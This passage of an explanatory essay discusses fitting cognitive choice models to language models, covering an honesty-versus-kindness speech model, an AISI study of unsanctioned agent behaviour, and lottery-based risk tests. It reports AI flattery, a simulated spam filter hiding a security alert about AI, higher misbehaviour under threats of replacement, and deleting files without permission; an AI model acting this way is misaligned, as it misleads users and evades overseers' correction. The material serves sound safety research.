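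Here a user can rely only on the choice rates that researchers observed, in the exact conditions where they observed them. For anything else, protection has to come from outside the language model. For example, a brokerage could use ordinary software to reject any trade that risks more than £50. That limit holds whatever the agent's parameters are, and it is easier to check than a forecast of the agent's choices.

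### Polite speech as a favourable case

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, which comes from a different field, is the most encouraging example of the first case. It applies a model of how people choose between honesty and kindness. For example, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker answers with one of eight phrases: four descriptions, such as "terrible" or "amazing", and their negations.

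In the cognitive model, the speaker has three goals. The informational goal favours phrases that help the listener infer the true rating. The social goal favours phrases that lead the listener to infer a high one. The presentational goal concerns how the speaker comes across, for example as someone who is honest but also kind. The model gives each phrase u a total value:

U(u) = ω_inf × U_inf(u) + ω_soc × U_soc(u) + ω_pre × U_pre(u)

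The three weights ω show how much each goal matters. The probability of a phrase is proportional to e^(αU), where α has the same role as choice sensitivity in the gambling studies. Another parameter, φ, describes the impression the speaker wants to make, from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative.

A simplified example with two phrases and no presentational goal shows how the weights work. Suppose the true rating is one star. A listener who hears "terrible" gives one star a probability of 80% and expects 1.2 stars, while a listener who hears "not amazing" gives it 20% and expects 2.5 stars. The informational value of a phrase is the logarithm of the probability the listener gives to the true rating, so it is −0.22 for "terrible" and −1.61 for "not amazing". The social value is the expected number of stars. With α at 4, a speaker says "terrible" 91% of the time if 70% of the weight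 is on information, and "not amazing" 88% of the time if 70% is on kindness.

The researchers fitted the full model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, all of which newer models have since replaced. On held-out answers, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. The fitted weights therefore carry information, but random parameters are easy to beat. A stronger baseline would predict answers from how often each language model had used each phrase for each star rating. The held-out data also covered the same combinations of prompts and reasoning settings as the full data set, so it tested the fitted model on new answers more than on new situations.

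The parameters shifted in sensible directions when the researchers changed the instructions. Telling the models to be informative raised the weight on information, and telling them to make the listener feel good lowered it. People's weights also shifted with their instructions, but less. Reasoning before answering raised φ by about 0.2, so the models chose phrases that made the speaker look more informative and less kind.

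The researchers also predicted that flattery would show up in the parameters as a high weight on appearing kind and little weight on informing the listener or improving how they feel. They found this pattern when they told models to make someone feel good, and it was strongest when the models could reason a little. Testing models deliberately trained to flatter would be a stronger check.

A second experiment tracked the weights during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two sets of preference data with each of two training methods, giving eight combinations. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. A data set that emphasises following instructions and telling the truth produced a higher weight on information, and one that emphasises harmlessness produced a higher weight on kindness. But the starting model mattered more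 than the data or the method. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout, and training on the same data didn't make their weights converge.

If the starting model largely determines the balance between honesty and kindness, changing the preference data may not be enough to correct it, and a developer may already be able to see the problem in an early checkpoint. The developer can also use the fitted weights to state a target, such as a minimum value for ω_inf, though the experiment can't determine what that minimum should be.

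The model is still narrow in scope, covering eight phrases in multiple-choice questions about someone's work. When the researchers tried to extend it to free text, smaller language models failed to generate a set of alternative phrases that covered all the ratings. The researchers also note that these three goals come from studies of people and may not be the ones that best describe a language model.

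### Predicting unsanctioned behaviour

Safety researchers would most like a specification for behaviour that is rarer and more serious than a tactful remark. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines when language models take actions that people would disapprove of. It covers 23 models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 11 simulated environments. In one, an AI spam filter can hide a security alert about AI by marking it as spam.

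The researchers independently varied 12 features of each environment, as far as its design allowed. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own aims, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goals and people's. The other six were non-strategic, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text. They then fitted logistic regressions to 628,653 samples to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. Strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of the explanation overall, and for between 30% and 70% in most models.

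These estimates describe relative changes, so predicting a rate from them also requires a baseline rate. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, but a rate of 33% to about 50%. The researchers had also adjusted the environments until unsanctioned behaviour appeared often enough to study, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in normal use.

The regression resembles the choice rules in earlier sections, but it doesn't represent what the language model believes or is trying to achieve. It can show that a threat of replacement raises the odds that the model hides a message, but not whether the model is trying to preserve itself or imitating a familiar story. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't manage to build an explicit cognitive model of the decisions. They call for researchers to make existing theories of AI decision-making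 testable by experiment.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, describes three ways to guess how powerful future AI systems will behave. Researchers can extrapolate from current models, work out the best strategies for agents with unlimited computing power, or do the same for agents with limited computing power. Under the heading of bounded rationality, AISI asks whether behavioural economics or another field offers an approach that makes meaningfully different predictions. The answer matters because safety measures designed for one kind of agent may fail with another.

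For simple gambles with stated odds, human choice models currently add little to these three approaches, because most of the newest models maximise expected value. Extrapolating from earlier models has a mixed record even on this easy task. The certainty equivalent of the smallest GPT models fell from 8.97 tokens in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, which suggested growing caution. In GPT-5.6, however, it was within half a token of the expected-value benchmark. Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than its rivals, and Opus 5.5 refused many of the choices.

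A cognitive model is more useful where calculation is difficult and the system must decide what to consider, when to stop and which information to trust. Resource-rational analysis addresses such problems and belongs with AISI's approach based on limited computation. However, the evidence that it describes language models is still weak.

### Do lottery choices say anything about long tasks?

The main objection to using these fits as specifications is that an agent booking travel or managing servers rarely chooses between two lotteries. It takes many steps, discovers its options along the way, and has to guess the odds. Mikaelson and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results.

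Evidence from people supports the objection. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a review by Holt and Laury that found little sign that people's attitudes to risk carry over from one experimental task to another, or that such tasks explain the risks they say they take in life. There is no obvious reason to expect more consistency from language models, except those that apply the same calculation everywhere.

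Even those may behave differently in agentic tasks. An agent that cares about outcomes should respond strongly to whether an action would work, but in *Propensity Inference* this had only a small effect on unsanctioned behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were responding more to the salient parts of the story than to consequences. They add that the models may have missed the cues about whether an action would work, which were subtler than the cues about threats.

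Small errors also compound over long tasks. If an equation predicts each choice with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 choices in a sequence right only 36% of the time. An early error can matter more than this figure suggests, because the agent then faces different choices from the ones the equation assumed.

One reply is that a lottery test can be useful without predicting a long task, just as a thermometer can show that a patient is ill without identifying the disease. If an agent's λ has been 1.05 for a year and suddenly drops to 0.6, something about the system has changed, and its owner has reason to check its other behaviour before letting it continue. Lottery questions cost little to run, have exact benchmarks and take minutes to repeat after every update.

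This is a good reason to run the test, but it does little to justify trusting a normal result. An update could make an agent more willing to delete files without permission while leaving its lottery choices unchanged. The count of differences in *RADE* has the same limitation on a smaller scale, because it misses changes in content that don't change the type of outcome. For example, an agent would pass if it accepted the same trades but staked ten times as much on each.

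Researchers could measure how much reassurance a normal result provides. For a series of versions of the same model, they would record the lottery parameters and the rate of rule-breaking in simulated work. If conduct changed when the parameters changed, and rarely otherwise, an agent's owner could treat a steady λ as evidence that the agent's conduct had stayed the same. Without that relationship, the owner would have to test the agent on the work it actually does.
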